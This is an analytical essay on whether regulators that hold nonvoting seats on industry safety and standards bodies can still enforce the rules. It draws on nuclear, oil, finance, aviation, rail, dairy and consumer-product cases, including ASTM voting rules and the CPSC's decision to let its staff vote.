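# Regulators as nonvoting members of industry safety bodies and the risk to their enforcement role

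## Industry safety bodies and the regulator's two jobs

An industry safety body is an organisation that companies run, or mainly pay for, and that agrees safety practices or standards for its members. US nuclear operators have had one since 1979, and the oil industry writes many of its own standards through a trade association. A regulator is a public agency with legal power to make or enforce rules on those same companies. The two meet often, and safety bodies invite regulators to take part, in many cases as nonvoting members. Nonvoting members may attend meetings, receive the papers and speak. US federal policy expects this kind of contact. A circular from OMB, the White House budget office, gives guidance to agencies that take part in voluntary standards bodies and is meant to reduce their reliance on standards that only the government uses. A regulator in such a seat helps companies that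 it may later have to punish, which raises the question of whether it can do both jobs properly.

### Why competitors cooperate on safety

When one company has an accident, its competitors suffer too. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and by the end of the year the US nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history based on more than a hundred interviews, describes an appalling state of safety practice before the accident and treats INPO as a powerful force for change after it. The title fits the utilities' position, since few members of the public could tell a careful operator's reactor from a careless one's.

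Oil companies were in the same position in 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and 11 men died. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the presidential commission on the disaster held that the failures of the companies involved called the whole industry's safety culture into question. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, objected that a single incident should not cast doubt on everyone. API may have been right, but the accident still led to significant changes in the federal rules for deepwater drilling, which also bind companies that had nothing to do with the well.

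Firms also know things that the agency does not, including much of what it would need to judge a risk. For example, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling writes in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, that Halliburton, which cemented the Macondo well, used a cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Even within a firm, bad news often does not get passed on. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46 percent of crew members thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that government rules on hiring and pay make it hard for an agency to recruit and keep people who could interpret such information if they had it. He is writing about AI, but he finds the same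 problem in finance, where it helped motivate industry self-regulation nearly a century ago.

Most safety bodies write standards, which specify such things as how a valve should perform and how to test it. Many also pool incident data so that companies can learn from each other's failures. In August 2009, a well off Australia blew out because its cement seal had failed. Eight months later, the Macondo well blew out, and its cement was suspect. Nobody can show that a shared record would have prevented the second blowout, but the people planning the Macondo well should have had a record of the first.

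Some bodies also organise peer review, in which experienced people from the industry inspect each other's plants. When the commission reported in 2011, INPO was inspecting 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The sites had 104 reactors and were run by 26 utilities, and each inspection took five to six weeks. INPO gives every site a grade from 1, the best, to 4, and does not publish the results. Such a system works largely because chief executives can put pressure on a struggling company in a way that outsiders cannot, and the commission wanted oil executives to do the same.

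How far other industries can copy INPO is open to doubt. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that oil exploration is more fragmented than nuclear power, that its operations move around, and that there can be more than one right way to drill a well. Joint action by oil executives also raises antitrust concerns, because competitors who meet to discuss safety could end up fixing prices or shutting out rivals. Companies also worry about giving away trade secrets. The commission's chapter carries the motto "Safety is not proprietary", a good principle that may not hold for a firm with a drilling technique its rivals lack. Another difficulty is that the API both sets the industry's standards and defends the industry in public. Safety+Health reported that the commission was dubious of the API's efforts.

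### How consensus works

These bodies usually decide by consensus. The standard American definition comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, a guide to how one set of laser safety standards is developed, quotes ANSI's definition of consensus as "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity" among the parties that the standard directly affects. The definition also requires the group to consider every objection and try to resolve it.

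On a committee of twelve companies, a vote of seven to five would be a majority but not a consensus. Ten to two may be enough, provided that the ten have listened to the other two and tried to meet their concerns. The two cannot veto the standard, but they can make the others explain themselves and, in practice, slow the process. Persuasion before the vote therefore matters a good deal, and a consensus standard tends to be one that the more reluctant firms can accept. This helps with compliance, since companies are more likely to follow a practice they agreed to, but it may also make the standard weaker than the best firms would have accepted.

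### The enforcement role

A safety body can advise, grade and embarrass its members, but it cannot fine them or make them recall a product unless the law gives it that power. Fines and recalls are part of the regulator's enforcement role, which is its power and duty to inspect companies, investigate what went wrong, order changes and impose penalties. The duty matters as much as the power because the public relies on the regulator to act even when doing so is awkward.

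BP's record before 2010, described in the commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, illustrates what this involves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated three accidents within two weeks at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, and found that the company had not controlled its operations as well as the law required. After a gas line ruptured on a BP platform in the North Sea in 2003, the company admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode, and paid a $290,000 fine. A pipeline leak at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska in 2006 cost it more than $20 million in fines and restitution.

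Enforcement did not clearly solve the problem. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that BP had not systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes that the British investigators had identified after Grangemouth. The commission thought that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce them as far as possible. It wanted the industry to police itself as a supplement to the government's work. If the commission is right, an agency that stays away from the industry's safety work gives up a chance to reduce risks further.

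### The two jobs in one meeting

Suppose an engineer from a product safety agency sits, without a vote, in a working group revising the standard for portable electric heaters. A company's designer mentions that the switch meant to cut the power when the heater falls over tends to stick once dust gets into it. The company has already sold 200,000 of these heaters. The designer brings it up because the group is rewriting the test for that switch and he wants a better test. He thinks this is what the group is for, and he expects the engineer to help. But a family with one of the heaters in a child's bedroom would expect the agency, now that its engineer knows, to investigate, order a recall if the fault is real, and penalise the company if it has been withholding the information.

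The engineer cannot fully do both jobs, and this conflict arises without anyone casting a vote. If she reports the remark to her agency's enforcement lawyers, the dangerous heaters will probably come off the market sooner, but designers from every company in the group will learn to be careful in front of her. If she doesn't report it, the group may write a better standard for future heaters while the existing ones stay where they are.

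Companies do withhold safety data for fear of punishment, according to people who try to get them to share it. Millam (2016), a vice president of the Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, wrote *Big Brother vs. Safety* after a meeting at which airline safety staff described their experience to carmakers. He noted the car industry's resistance to sharing data and said that airlines behave the same way in parts of the world where they see the aviation authority only as an enforcer. His post argues for trust and doesn't measure it, but the worry he describes is the same as the heater designer's.

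### Three ways to arrange the two sides

The legal position of the engineer's agency partly determines how hard her choice is. The nuclear industry funds INPO entirely, and no public agency supervises it or has to approve its decisions. The plants still answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but under separate law. An agency that attends the meetings of such an industry body is a guest, with whatever access the body chooses to give.

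A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public agency. (Thomas uses the term more loosely, to include unsupervised bodies such as the nuclear industry's, but supervision is the important distinction here.) The best-known American case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. FINRA oversees every US broker-dealer that does business with the public, more than 3,300 firms in 2022 according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. It writes rules for these firms, examines their conduct, and enforces both its own rules and the federal securities laws. Membership is compulsory, as Thomas explains, and FINRA's sanctions range from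 fines to a permanent ban from the business. A firm can appeal a sanction within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is nearly as large as the SEC's.

The SEC can oversee FINRA's rules without being a member of FINRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC and explain its reasons. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes public comments, and then has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. It decides based on whether the rule is consistent with the securities laws. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, such as new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but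 the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, and it can reduce or set aside a penalty FINRA has imposed on a member. If FINRA has no reasonable excuse for failing to enforce the rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its officers, or suspend or revoke its registration.

These formal powers are strong, but their value depends on how the SEC uses them. GAO counted 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programmes that began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and described follow-up reviews of whether FINRA had corrected significant deficiencies. An earlier GAO audit, however, found that some of FINRA's programmes had historically received regular oversight and others little or none.

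In a joint government-industry team, the agency is an equal partner in decisions. In the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, for instance, officials and airlines study the largest risks and decide together how to address them. According to Millam, the Federal Aviation Administration still inspects airlines and reserves enforcement for those that will not or cannot meet basic standards. The agency therefore helps choose safety measures and later judges the companies that carry them out.

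### The two risks

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to favour the regulated industry's interest over the public's, and long cooperation with companies may encourage it. An enforcement conflict occurs when a regulator's duty to enforce clashes with what it owes the safety body, such as confidentiality or support. The engineer who has just heard about the heater faces this conflict.

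OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) names FINRA as the model. But the companies plan to run it without government oversight, according to unnamed people in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The voluntary safety accord that these three and three other companies signed at the White House that month also designates no federal agency to supervise them, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The SEC oversees FINRA, and without a similar overseer the new body would be much closer to INPO. An agency could then follow its work from the inside only if the body offered it a seat.

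## What a seat without a vote gives and withholds

A seat on an industry safety body carries several separate rights, which vary from one body to another. The engineer in the heater group has no vote, but depending on her other rights, she could still have a good deal of influence or almost none. She may get the draft standard a month before the meeting or first see it when she sits down. The chair may let her speak whenever she likes or only after the companies have finished.

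### The rights in a seat

An official who attends meetings can hear what worries the companies, and if she also sees drafts, she can learn what they plan to do while there is still time to change it. If she can speak but not propose text, she depends on a member to write her point into the draft. The right to propose text lets her give the group a wording to accept, amend or reject.

A vote counts towards the result, while a right to block lets its holder stop the body from proceeding. Under the usual American definition of consensus, nobody has a right to block. The chair sets the agenda and can often decide when to end discussion. An agency may also have concurrence power, which is a right, separate from the vote, to accept or refuse the body's decisions. This power normally comes from a law or an agreement, and an agency can have it without a seat, as the SEC does with FINRA's rules.

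Titles are a rough guide to who has which rights. A liaison, for example, carries information between two bodies whose work overlaps. An ex officio member sits because of an office she holds, such as head of an agency, and the title leaves open whether she votes. The usual pattern is as follows, although any charter can depart from it:

| Right | Observer | Liaison | Nonvoting member | Ex officio member | Full member |
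|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See drafts | Often | Where they concern the other body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak | When invited | For the other body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose text | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Vote | No | No | No | Depends on the charter | Yes |
| Block alone | No | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Chair | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | If chosen |

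None of these titles brings concurrence power with it.

### A ballot with numbers

Suppose the heater standard belongs to ASTM International, an American organisation whose committees write voluntary standards for products and materials. Under its *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), people can join a committee if they represent an interest that makes, uses, buys or regulates the product, so an agency can be a full member. Each separate interest gets at most one vote that counts towards the result. On committees that deal with goods for sale, producers can't have more counted votes than everyone else combined.

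A draft normally goes to a subcommittee and then to the main committee. At each stage, at least 60 percent of the members with counted votes must return their ballots. Excluding abstentions, two thirds of the votes cast in the subcommittee and 90 percent of those cast in the main committee must be yes.

On a main committee with 40 counted votes, then, at least 24 ballots have to come back. If nobody abstains, it takes very few opponents to stop a draft, and many fewer than under the subcommittee's two-thirds rule:

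| Ballots returned | Yes votes needed for 90 percent | No votes that stop the draft | No votes needed to stop it under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22 | 3 | 9 |
| 30 | 27 | 4 | 11 |
| 40 | 36 | 5 | 14 |

Suppose 30 members, including the agency, return ballots. The agency finds the new test for the tip-over switch too easy because the laboratory tests the switch clean, and three other members oppose the draft for other reasons. If the agency votes yes anyway, the draft passes by 27 to 3, exactly the required 90 percent. If it votes no, the count is 26 to 4, or 86.7 percent, and the draft fails. The draft also fails if the agency abstains, because 26 out of 29 is only 89.7 percent, so abstaining may not keep an agency out of the decision.

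Most ballots won't be so close. With only one other opponent, the draft would pass whatever the agency did.

But a no vote has an effect regardless of the count. ASTM requires the voter to give written reasons, and the draft comes off the ballot unless the subcommittee passes a motion that the objection is unpersuasive or unrelated to the draft. The motion needs two thirds of the yes and no votes, and whoever proposes it has to explain why.

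Suppose the agency is the only opponent and the main committee has backed the draft 29 to 1. At the subcommittee's next meeting, 18 members vote on whether the agency's objection is unpersuasive. The draft can proceed only if at least 12 of them vote against the agency, so seven members who side with it can stop the draft.

If the motion passes, the main committee must also endorse it by a two-thirds vote. If both groups decided in meetings, the agency then has 30 days to request another subcommittee ballot, which also needs a two-thirds majority. Finally, a separate ASTM committee checks that everyone followed the procedure. If the companies decide it would be easier to add dust to the test, the revised draft has to go through the ballots again, each of which stays open for at least 30 days.

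### The same objection without a counted vote

All members of ASTM International can vote in the committees they belong to, so strictly speaking it has no nonvoting members. But ASTM doesn't count the votes of some members, many of which are companies. Its *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements* describes waiting lists of producers who take part and cast votes that aren't counted, because counting them would give industry too large a share.

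The subcommittee must handle a nonvoting member's written objection in the same way as anyone else's, so it would still take 12 of 18 votes to dismiss the agency's objection, even if no one else objected. But she isn't counted in the voting percentages, and she has no say on whether an objection is persuasive, including her own. An agency can also choose not to vote. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, has its own rule on when its staff may vote.

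When an agency gives up its counted vote, a company can lose one too. If the agency sits on a committee of 20 producers and 20 others, only 19 non-producer votes remain. The committee would then have to find another non-producer or take a counted vote away from a producer.

An official who isn't a member and can only speak is much worse off, at least formally. If the engineer says in the meeting that the test should include dust, nobody has to answer her. Her comment may not appear in the minutes either, because ASTM wants them to summarise the state of the drafts, the handling of no votes and the next steps rather than record the discussion. ASTM also bans electronic recording. She can send a written statement, which ASTM will pass to the subcommittee for consideration, but the statement doesn't affect the outcome of the ballot.

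The agency's nonvoting representative needs a voting member to adopt her point before it carries formal weight. If a testing laboratory votes no and copies her reasons into its ballot, the subcommittee has to address them just as if the agency had cast the vote.

The engineer's best chance probably comes before any ballot. An ASTM subcommittee can set up a task group for a particular job, such as developing a new switch test. People can take part without belonging to ASTM, formal votes aren't required, and there are few other rules. In the group, she can do almost anything a company's designer can. If the draft already includes a dust test when it reaches the subcommittee, the test's opponents are the ones who have to object.

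### Why consensus narrows the gap

Opponents of a draft need 15 of 30 votes to stop it under simple majority rule, but only four under ASTM's 90 percent rule. An engineer without a vote can therefore stop a draft under ASTM's rule by convincing four members to vote against it. The duty to answer objections also helps her, since a single member who takes up her point can force a discussion of it.

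Under a rule that lets a few opponents stop a draft, a vote is worth more when the ballot is close, because one vote in four matters more than one in 15. But such a rule also gives the committee a strong reason to find out about objections early and settle them, so there may be little left to decide by the time it votes. Most of the persuading then takes place at a stage when a vote isn't needed.

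A regulator without a vote also has influence because of its legal powers outside the body. If an agency calls a test inadequate, companies have to consider whether it might impose a stricter one by law. The agency's official may well influence them more than a university professor who can vote.

However, this makes it easier to stop a draft than to improve one. Four companies can stop a tougher test as easily as the agency's four allies can stop a weak one. If a draft fails, the old standard stays in place, so an agency that thinks the new test is too weak may have to choose between a small improvement and none. A long deadlock could be worse, because ASTM withdraws standards that its committees fail to renew, normally after the eighth year.

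### The aviation team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, treated the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a full party to its decisions. CAST's slides from 2017 list the FAA as a government participant, alongside manufacturers, airline associations and a pilots' union, and describe the team's method as consensus decision-making with voluntary commitments. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) also credits CAST with showing that government and industry can reach consensus on the major risks. Under this arrangement, CAST can hardly adopt a measure that the FAA opposes, and the FAA cannot use CAST to impose measures on the airlines.

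The same slides mark four participants as observers: the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, the European Union's aviation regulator, the United Nations' aviation agency, and the international airline association. Observer status therefore isn't reserved for public agencies. The slides don't explain why these four are observers, but the accident investigators have an obvious reason to keep their distance. After a crash, they may have to ask whether a measure the team chose was good enough. The FAA is less well placed to do that because it helped choose the measure.

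The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and similar groups have since moved into a new US Aviation Safety Team, partly to strengthen decision-making by executives, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a summary of CAST's programme. The FAA's position there depends on the new team's rules.

### The railway board

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has a weaker seat at the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) but more power outside it. ORR's duties include health and safety. RSSB's members, who include train operators, infrastructure managers and suppliers, own and fund it, and its committees agree the standards for the main line railway. RSSB's *Industry Standards Coordination Committee* lists ORR as an observer on the committee that oversees this work.

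ORR and the transport department also observe RSSB's board. When ORR (2016) reviewed RSSB, it found agreement that the observers should stay, and one train operator thought they made the board's decisions more transparent. This is weak evidence, because ORR was asking companies it regulates about its own seat. Still, it's plausible that directors take more care over their reasons when the regulator is in the room.

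ORR's stronger position comes from approving the rules under which the committees work. These rules form a Code, which covers how the industry creates, changes and publishes standards and how companies may depart from them. According to RSSB's *Railway Standards Code and Standards Manual*, ORR approves the Code, which requires consensus in all standards work. RSSB's members must agree to any changes at their annual meeting, and ORR must then approve them, according to RSSB's *Consultation about Improved Standards Committee Processes*. Another RSSB page notes that only the industry committee has to approve a more detailed manual.

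ORR also approves changes to RSSB's constitution. In February, Fleming (*RSSB's Proposals for Change*, 2014) sent ORR amendments that RSSB's members had agreed a week earlier. Twelve days later Prosser (2014), ORR's director of railway safety, replied that ORR was content. That August, Prosser (*Rail for London Membership of RSSB*, 2014) approved a new member more than five weeks after its membership was due to begin, and made clear that this was an exception. These approvals look fairly routine. RSSB may have consulted ORR informally beforehand, or ORR may have had few concerns.

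The power to refuse changes also does not help to get changes made. In 2010 ORR advised RSSB to allow majority voting when a standards committee clearly couldn't agree, to reduce delay and unnecessary compromise. RSSB rejected the advice. In its 2016 review, ORR still found that the consensus process added time and expense. Five of the 21 standards projects completed in a recent six-month period had finished more than a year late, although projects overran for various reasons.

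The industry adopted a similar idea much later. RSSB heard complaints during its own review that consensus was slow and could lead to poor results. In response, RSSB set up a leadership group of senior executives, which was due to first meet in January 2026. When a committee cannot agree, the group can decide by simple majority, according to RSSB's *Rail standards control costs and stimulate growth*. RSSB confirmed when it appointed the group's chair that these decisions are binding. Government and regulators attend as observers.

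This probably reduces ORR's influence in the committees slightly. Under consensus, an observer could keep a question open by convincing one determined member, but now the leadership group can outvote that member.

### The milk conference

The National Conference on Interstate Milk Shipments works on the sanitary rules that US states apply to dairy farms and milk plants. The member states direct and control it, according to *MOU 225-78-1000*, its agreement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it isn't strictly an industry safety body. But companies are heavily involved, and people from dairy cooperatives chair three of its councils. The FDA enforces federal food law, including the rules for milk that crosses state lines.

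State delegates decide on proposals every two years. At one conference in Salt Lake City they adopted 56 of 105, according to *Industry Teamwork Helps to Expand Grade A Processing Options at NCIMS*, an account by IDFA, the dairy processors' trade association. The FDA responds afterwards. NMPF, the milk producers' federation, says that at a later meeting of the conference's executive board, in October, the FDA would concur or not concur with every proposal the conference had passed.

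The FDA clearly has concurrence power, which differs from ORR's power. ORR approves how the railway makes its standards, while the FDA says whether it concurs with each proposal. The SEC has both kinds of power over FINRA.

Concurrence power can also affect what happens before the vote. IDFA credited its success at Salt Lake City partly to groundwork with state and FDA regulators. The tactic makes sense, because winning over the delegates would be wasted effort if the FDA then refused the result, though a lobby group also has reasons to boast of its good relations with officials.

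### Influence and responsibility

An agency that wants to stop a bad standard is best off with concurrence power, which means the standard can't pass without its agreement. If it wants a better standard, access to early drafts and the right to propose text are more useful, because a refusal only makes the companies negotiate again. A single vote is usually less useful than either. It can decide a close ballot, but a written objection that the committee must answer can have much of the same effect.

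A regulator can influence a committee by choosing who chairs it. The charter of the FAA's committee on airline training lets the agency's safety chief appoint the FAA co-chair and choose the industry co-chair from among the members (FAA, 2025). The same official receives the committee's recommendations. Because the FAA has so much control over who leads the discussion and what happens to the results, it has little need to win a vote.

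A nonvoting member's responsibility depends on rights other than the vote, such as the right to attend meetings. The heater engineer has to decide what to do about the sticking switch because she was in the room, even though she has no vote.

A vote makes the agency partly responsible for the standard, along with everyone else who voted. An agency with concurrence power bears more responsibility because it decides alone. If the FDA accepted a cleaning method for milk tanks and the method later proved unsafe, the agency would find it awkward to blame a dairy that had followed it.

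Refusing the vote can also leave an agency with less evidence that it raised a concern. When a member votes no, an ASTM subcommittee must record in its minutes how it handled the objection, with the vote count and the reasons. It doesn't have to record comments made in a meeting, and ASTM's policy is to discard notes and drafts. If heaters that meet the new standard later cause fires, an engineer who raised the dust problem only in a meeting may be unable to prove it.

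## Whether a regulator should have a vote

A vote would put the heater engineer's objection on record, but some agencies refuse to vote because they think it would compromise them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for products like her heaters, barred its staff from voting in standards groups for about 40 years, until 2016. It explained both the ban and the decision to lift it, so its experience is the closest thing to a test of whether withholding the vote protects a regulator.

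### The argument for withholding the vote

The case against voting has three premises:

1. An agency that votes on a standard becomes one of its authors.
2. An author cannot credibly act against a company that followed the standard, or impose a stricter rule of its own.
3. An agency that takes part without voting is not an author.

If the first two premises are true, voting damages the enforcement role. Giving up the vote avoids that damage only if the third is also true. If an agency becomes an author simply by helping to write the text, it gives up a say in the result without protecting its enforcement role.

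Suppose the engineer's agency voted for the switch test without dust and later wanted a recall because dust was causing fires. Meeting a voluntary standard does not legally protect a product from a recall, but the company could embarrass the agency by pointing to its vote.

The company could also use the vote to oppose a mandatory rule. Under federal law, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it, as two CPSC lawyers, Pollitzer and House (2015), explain in *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. Part 1031*. To impose a dust test on an industry that already follows the existing standard, the agency would therefore have to find that standard inadequate. A yes vote from its own engineer would make that finding harder to defend.

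### Does a vote make the agency an author?

Whether a regulator should have a vote depends partly on how it would use it. The agency endorses the text only if it votes yes, and a no vote makes a later, stricter rule easier to defend. An agency could decide to vote only when it objects, but the other members would soon interpret its abstentions as approval.

The agency is also just one voter among many, and nobody would normally credit a standard to one yes vote out of 30. But companies may see a regulator's vote differently from a testing laboratory's, since the laboratory can't order a recall. When the CPSC proposed to let its staff vote, several commenters argued that people could mistake any staff position for the Commission's.

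The CPSC answered that its staff do not speak for it. The Commission has five seats, and only a majority vote of the commissioners sets its official position. Under the 2016 rule, a staff vote represents the staff's views and does not bind the Commission. Staff attach a disclaimer if anyone might misread the vote. This legal distinction is reasonable, but a journalist or a jury may not notice it, and it is less clear in practice because the commissioners often act on staff recommendations.

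### Can an author still enforce?

Agencies regularly enforce and tighten rules they wrote alone. A city that set a speed limit can fine drivers who break it and lower the limit if people keep getting hurt.

A consensus standard is different because the agency has agreed on it with the companies. A heater maker may have accepted an expensive switch test because it believed the agency would then leave the matter alone. If the agency imposes a stricter test a year later, the company will feel cheated and may be less open at the next meeting. A vote is therefore most likely to constrain an agency when it was part of a bargain.

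One commenter wanted to turn such a bargain into a rule. The commenter argued that if an ASTM subcommittee dismissed a staff member's negative vote as unpersuasive, the CPSC should leave the staff's suggestion out of any mandatory standard based on the text. The CPSC refused, because staff opinions are separate from Commission decisions. It was right to refuse, because under such a rule a committee that includes the regulated companies could have limited the agency's legal powers by outvoting one engineer.

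The CPSC has since gone further than a standard on which its staff voted. The standard covered sets of small, powerful magnets sold to adults, which can cause serious internal injuries if a child swallows them. In 2020 an ASTM committee voted on four items dealing with objections to a draft on labelling and packaging the sets. CPSC staff voted on all four, the objections failed, and ASTM published the standard in March 2021. Staff were meanwhile preparing a proposal for a mandatory rule, according to *Voluntary Standards Activities Fiscal Year 2021 Mid-Year Report* (Edwards, 2021). The Commission adopted a mandatory rule in 2022.

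So an agency can vote on a standard and still regulate. But the magnet case doesn't prove that a yes vote is harmless, because Edwards gives no breakdown of how the staff voted. If they voted against the standard, a stricter rule was consistent with their votes.

The CPSC also overrode ASTM's nursing pillow standard after agency staff had been involved. Staff wrote to ASTM about a ballot on the standard in 2024. That October, the agency published a stricter rule because it thought this would further reduce the risk, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report*.

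### Does giving up the vote avoid authorship?

This is the weakest part of the argument. While the bar was in force, CPSC staff could give standards groups injury data, run laboratory tests and suggest wording. They could also object without voting by returning a ballot as an "abstention with comment". If the heater engineer drafts the dust test and the group adopts it word for word, she has helped write the standard whether or not she votes.

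Under the version of the CPSC's rule in the Federal Register's *Commission Involvement in Voluntary Standards* (2006), employees who had helped develop a standard and later evaluated it for the Commission had to disclose the extent of their involvement. More senior officials then had to review the evaluation. The CPSC thus partly acknowledged that employees can have a stake in a standard without voting on it, since otherwise there would be little reason for this safeguard.

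Still, a company's lawyer can make more use of a regulator's vote for a test than of the fact that its engineer came to several meetings and suggested some wording. The bar on voting therefore protects the appearance of independence more than independence itself. That appearance matters to an agency that needs the public's trust, but an agency that wanted to avoid authorship would also have to stop drafting and act more like the accident investigators who only observe the aviation team.

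Another safeguard in the CPSC's rule seems more useful. Since 1975 the agency has barred commissioners, their assistants, its lawyers and many senior managers from joining standards groups (CPSC, 1975), and the 2016 rule kept this exclusion. The excluded officials decide, or advise on, whether to rely on a voluntary standard or replace it. The engineer who votes on the heater standard therefore has no vote when the Commission decides whether the standard is good enough, although the commissioners may well ask for her advice.

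Voting in public also helps, because outsiders will probably notice if an agency keeps siding with the companies. CPSC staff can normally take part only in standards meetings that are open to the public, which the agency lists on its public calendar. In 2012 staff had to pull out of a conference call on Canadian window-covering standards because the Canadian organisation wouldn't let the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter listen, according to the newsletter's *CPSC Updates Its Rules on Staff Participation in Voluntary Standards* (2016).

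### What US law requires

Federal policy leans towards voting. In 1996 Congress directed agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies and to help develop them. The 1998 version of OMB Circular A-119 encouraged agency representatives to take part "on an equal basis with other members", and to vote at every stage unless their agency's law prohibited it.

GAO pointed out that the CPSC's ban was stricter than this guidance. The CPSC had said in 2006 that the circular did not apply to its rulemaking, and each agency sets its own policy on taking part in standards groups. Environmental Protection Agency staff, for instance, were already voting and had held leadership positions, according to one commenter.

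The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for federal employees to work on particular government matters in which they have a financial interest. It also treats an organisation's financial interests as the employee's own if she serves it as an officer, director, trustee or employee. An official on the board of a standards organisation could therefore break the law by working on a government decision that affected the organisation's finances, even if her agency had assigned her to the board. In 2013 the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the federal ethics rules, created an exemption for officials who serve a nonprofit organisation as officers, directors or trustees in their official capacity.

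The statute is therefore more relevant to board seats than to votes on standards. An engineer who votes in an ASTM subcommittee is not normally an officer or director of ASTM, so her vote alone shouldn't trigger the statute, though a directorship could, even if she never voted. When the commissioners debated the 2016 rule, Commissioner Marietta Robinson cited Justice Department views that voting and leadership roles are not conflicts, according to Product Safety Letter.

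The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. A commenter suggested that a standards group might become such a committee if a CPSC employee led it. The CPSC replied that these groups exist to write standards, not to advise the agency, no matter who leads them.

A harder problem is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give notice of most new rules and take public comments. Several commenters argued that a staff vote would carry so much weight that a voluntary standard would in effect become a rule without going through that process. The CPSC answered that the Act governs its own rulemaking, and that no voluntary standard becomes mandatory until the Commission or Congress makes it so.

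This answer works less well for high chairs than for heaters, because Congress has required the CPSC since 2008 to issue mandatory standards for durable infant and toddler products. Those standards must be substantially the same as the voluntary ones, or stricter if stricter requirements would further reduce the risk.

An ASTM standard can become federal law quickly. On 4 January 2021, ASTM notified the CPSC that it had revised its high chair standard. On 17 March staff recommended accepting the revision, and six days later the commissioners voted 4-0 to do so. The new text was due to take effect on 3 July unless the agency received a significant adverse comment. The public could object only after the text was finished. The agency still updates rules this way. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures* (2026) replaced ASTM's 2022 text for child safety gates with the 2025 version. For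 these products, a vote in an ASTM group is much closer to a vote on the law, so the case for caution is stronger.

### Why the CPSC changed its mind

The original rule barred CPSC staff from voting, formally approving a standard, or serving as chair or secretary. They could attend meetings and give their opinion of safety requirements. The CPSC revised the rule several times but kept these limits. In 2006 it said it was concerned that involvement in standards groups might lead it to favour an organisation or lose its independence, or make it look as if it had.

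In 2012 GAO recommended that the CPSC review its policy and study whether staff could take a more active role, such as voting and leading groups. It concluded that this could produce stronger standards without compromising the agency's independence. The CPSC agreed, and in *Commission Participation and Commission Employee Involvement in Voluntary Standards Activities* (Federal Register, 2013) it proposed to let staff vote and lead groups. It argued that voting should not fundamentally change anything because staff already gave their technical opinions before a ballot.

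If everyone already knows what the staff think, a vote does little harm but may not do much good either. The CPSC's main practical answer was that voting saves time, because a standards meeting can vote on dozens of proposals and a staff vote immediately shows the other members where the staff stand. Robert Adler, a commissioner who supported the change, still doubted the value of voting. He suggested that if a decision came down to a staff member's vote, the agency would already have failed to persuade people.

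The proposal drew 14 comments. According to a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman, *CPSC Staff Appear Set to Get Vote on Voluntary Standards*, some opposed both voting and leadership by staff, some supported both, and others supported only voting. Supporters thought members with a vote are often more engaged, and that staff involvement leads to better standards more quickly. They also hoped it would reduce the need for slow mandatory rulemaking.

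Much of the opposition concerned how companies would react. One commenter doubted that a manufacturer would disagree with a CPSC chair when the agency could take enforcement action against it. Another feared that a single no vote from the CPSC could discredit a standard that everyone else supported, and that manufacturers might stop taking part. Another concern was that an injured customer's lawyer could cite the no vote in a lawsuit as proof that the standard was unsafe.

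The CPSC replied that groups regularly disregarded its staff's views or voted against them, and kept working. It also said a vote would give lawyers nothing new, because they could already quote staff letters. The first reply is fair evidence that companies will disagree with CPSC staff. But it comes from the staff, who would find it hard to notice a company that had decided to keep quiet. It also describes a time when staff couldn't vote and almost never led anything.

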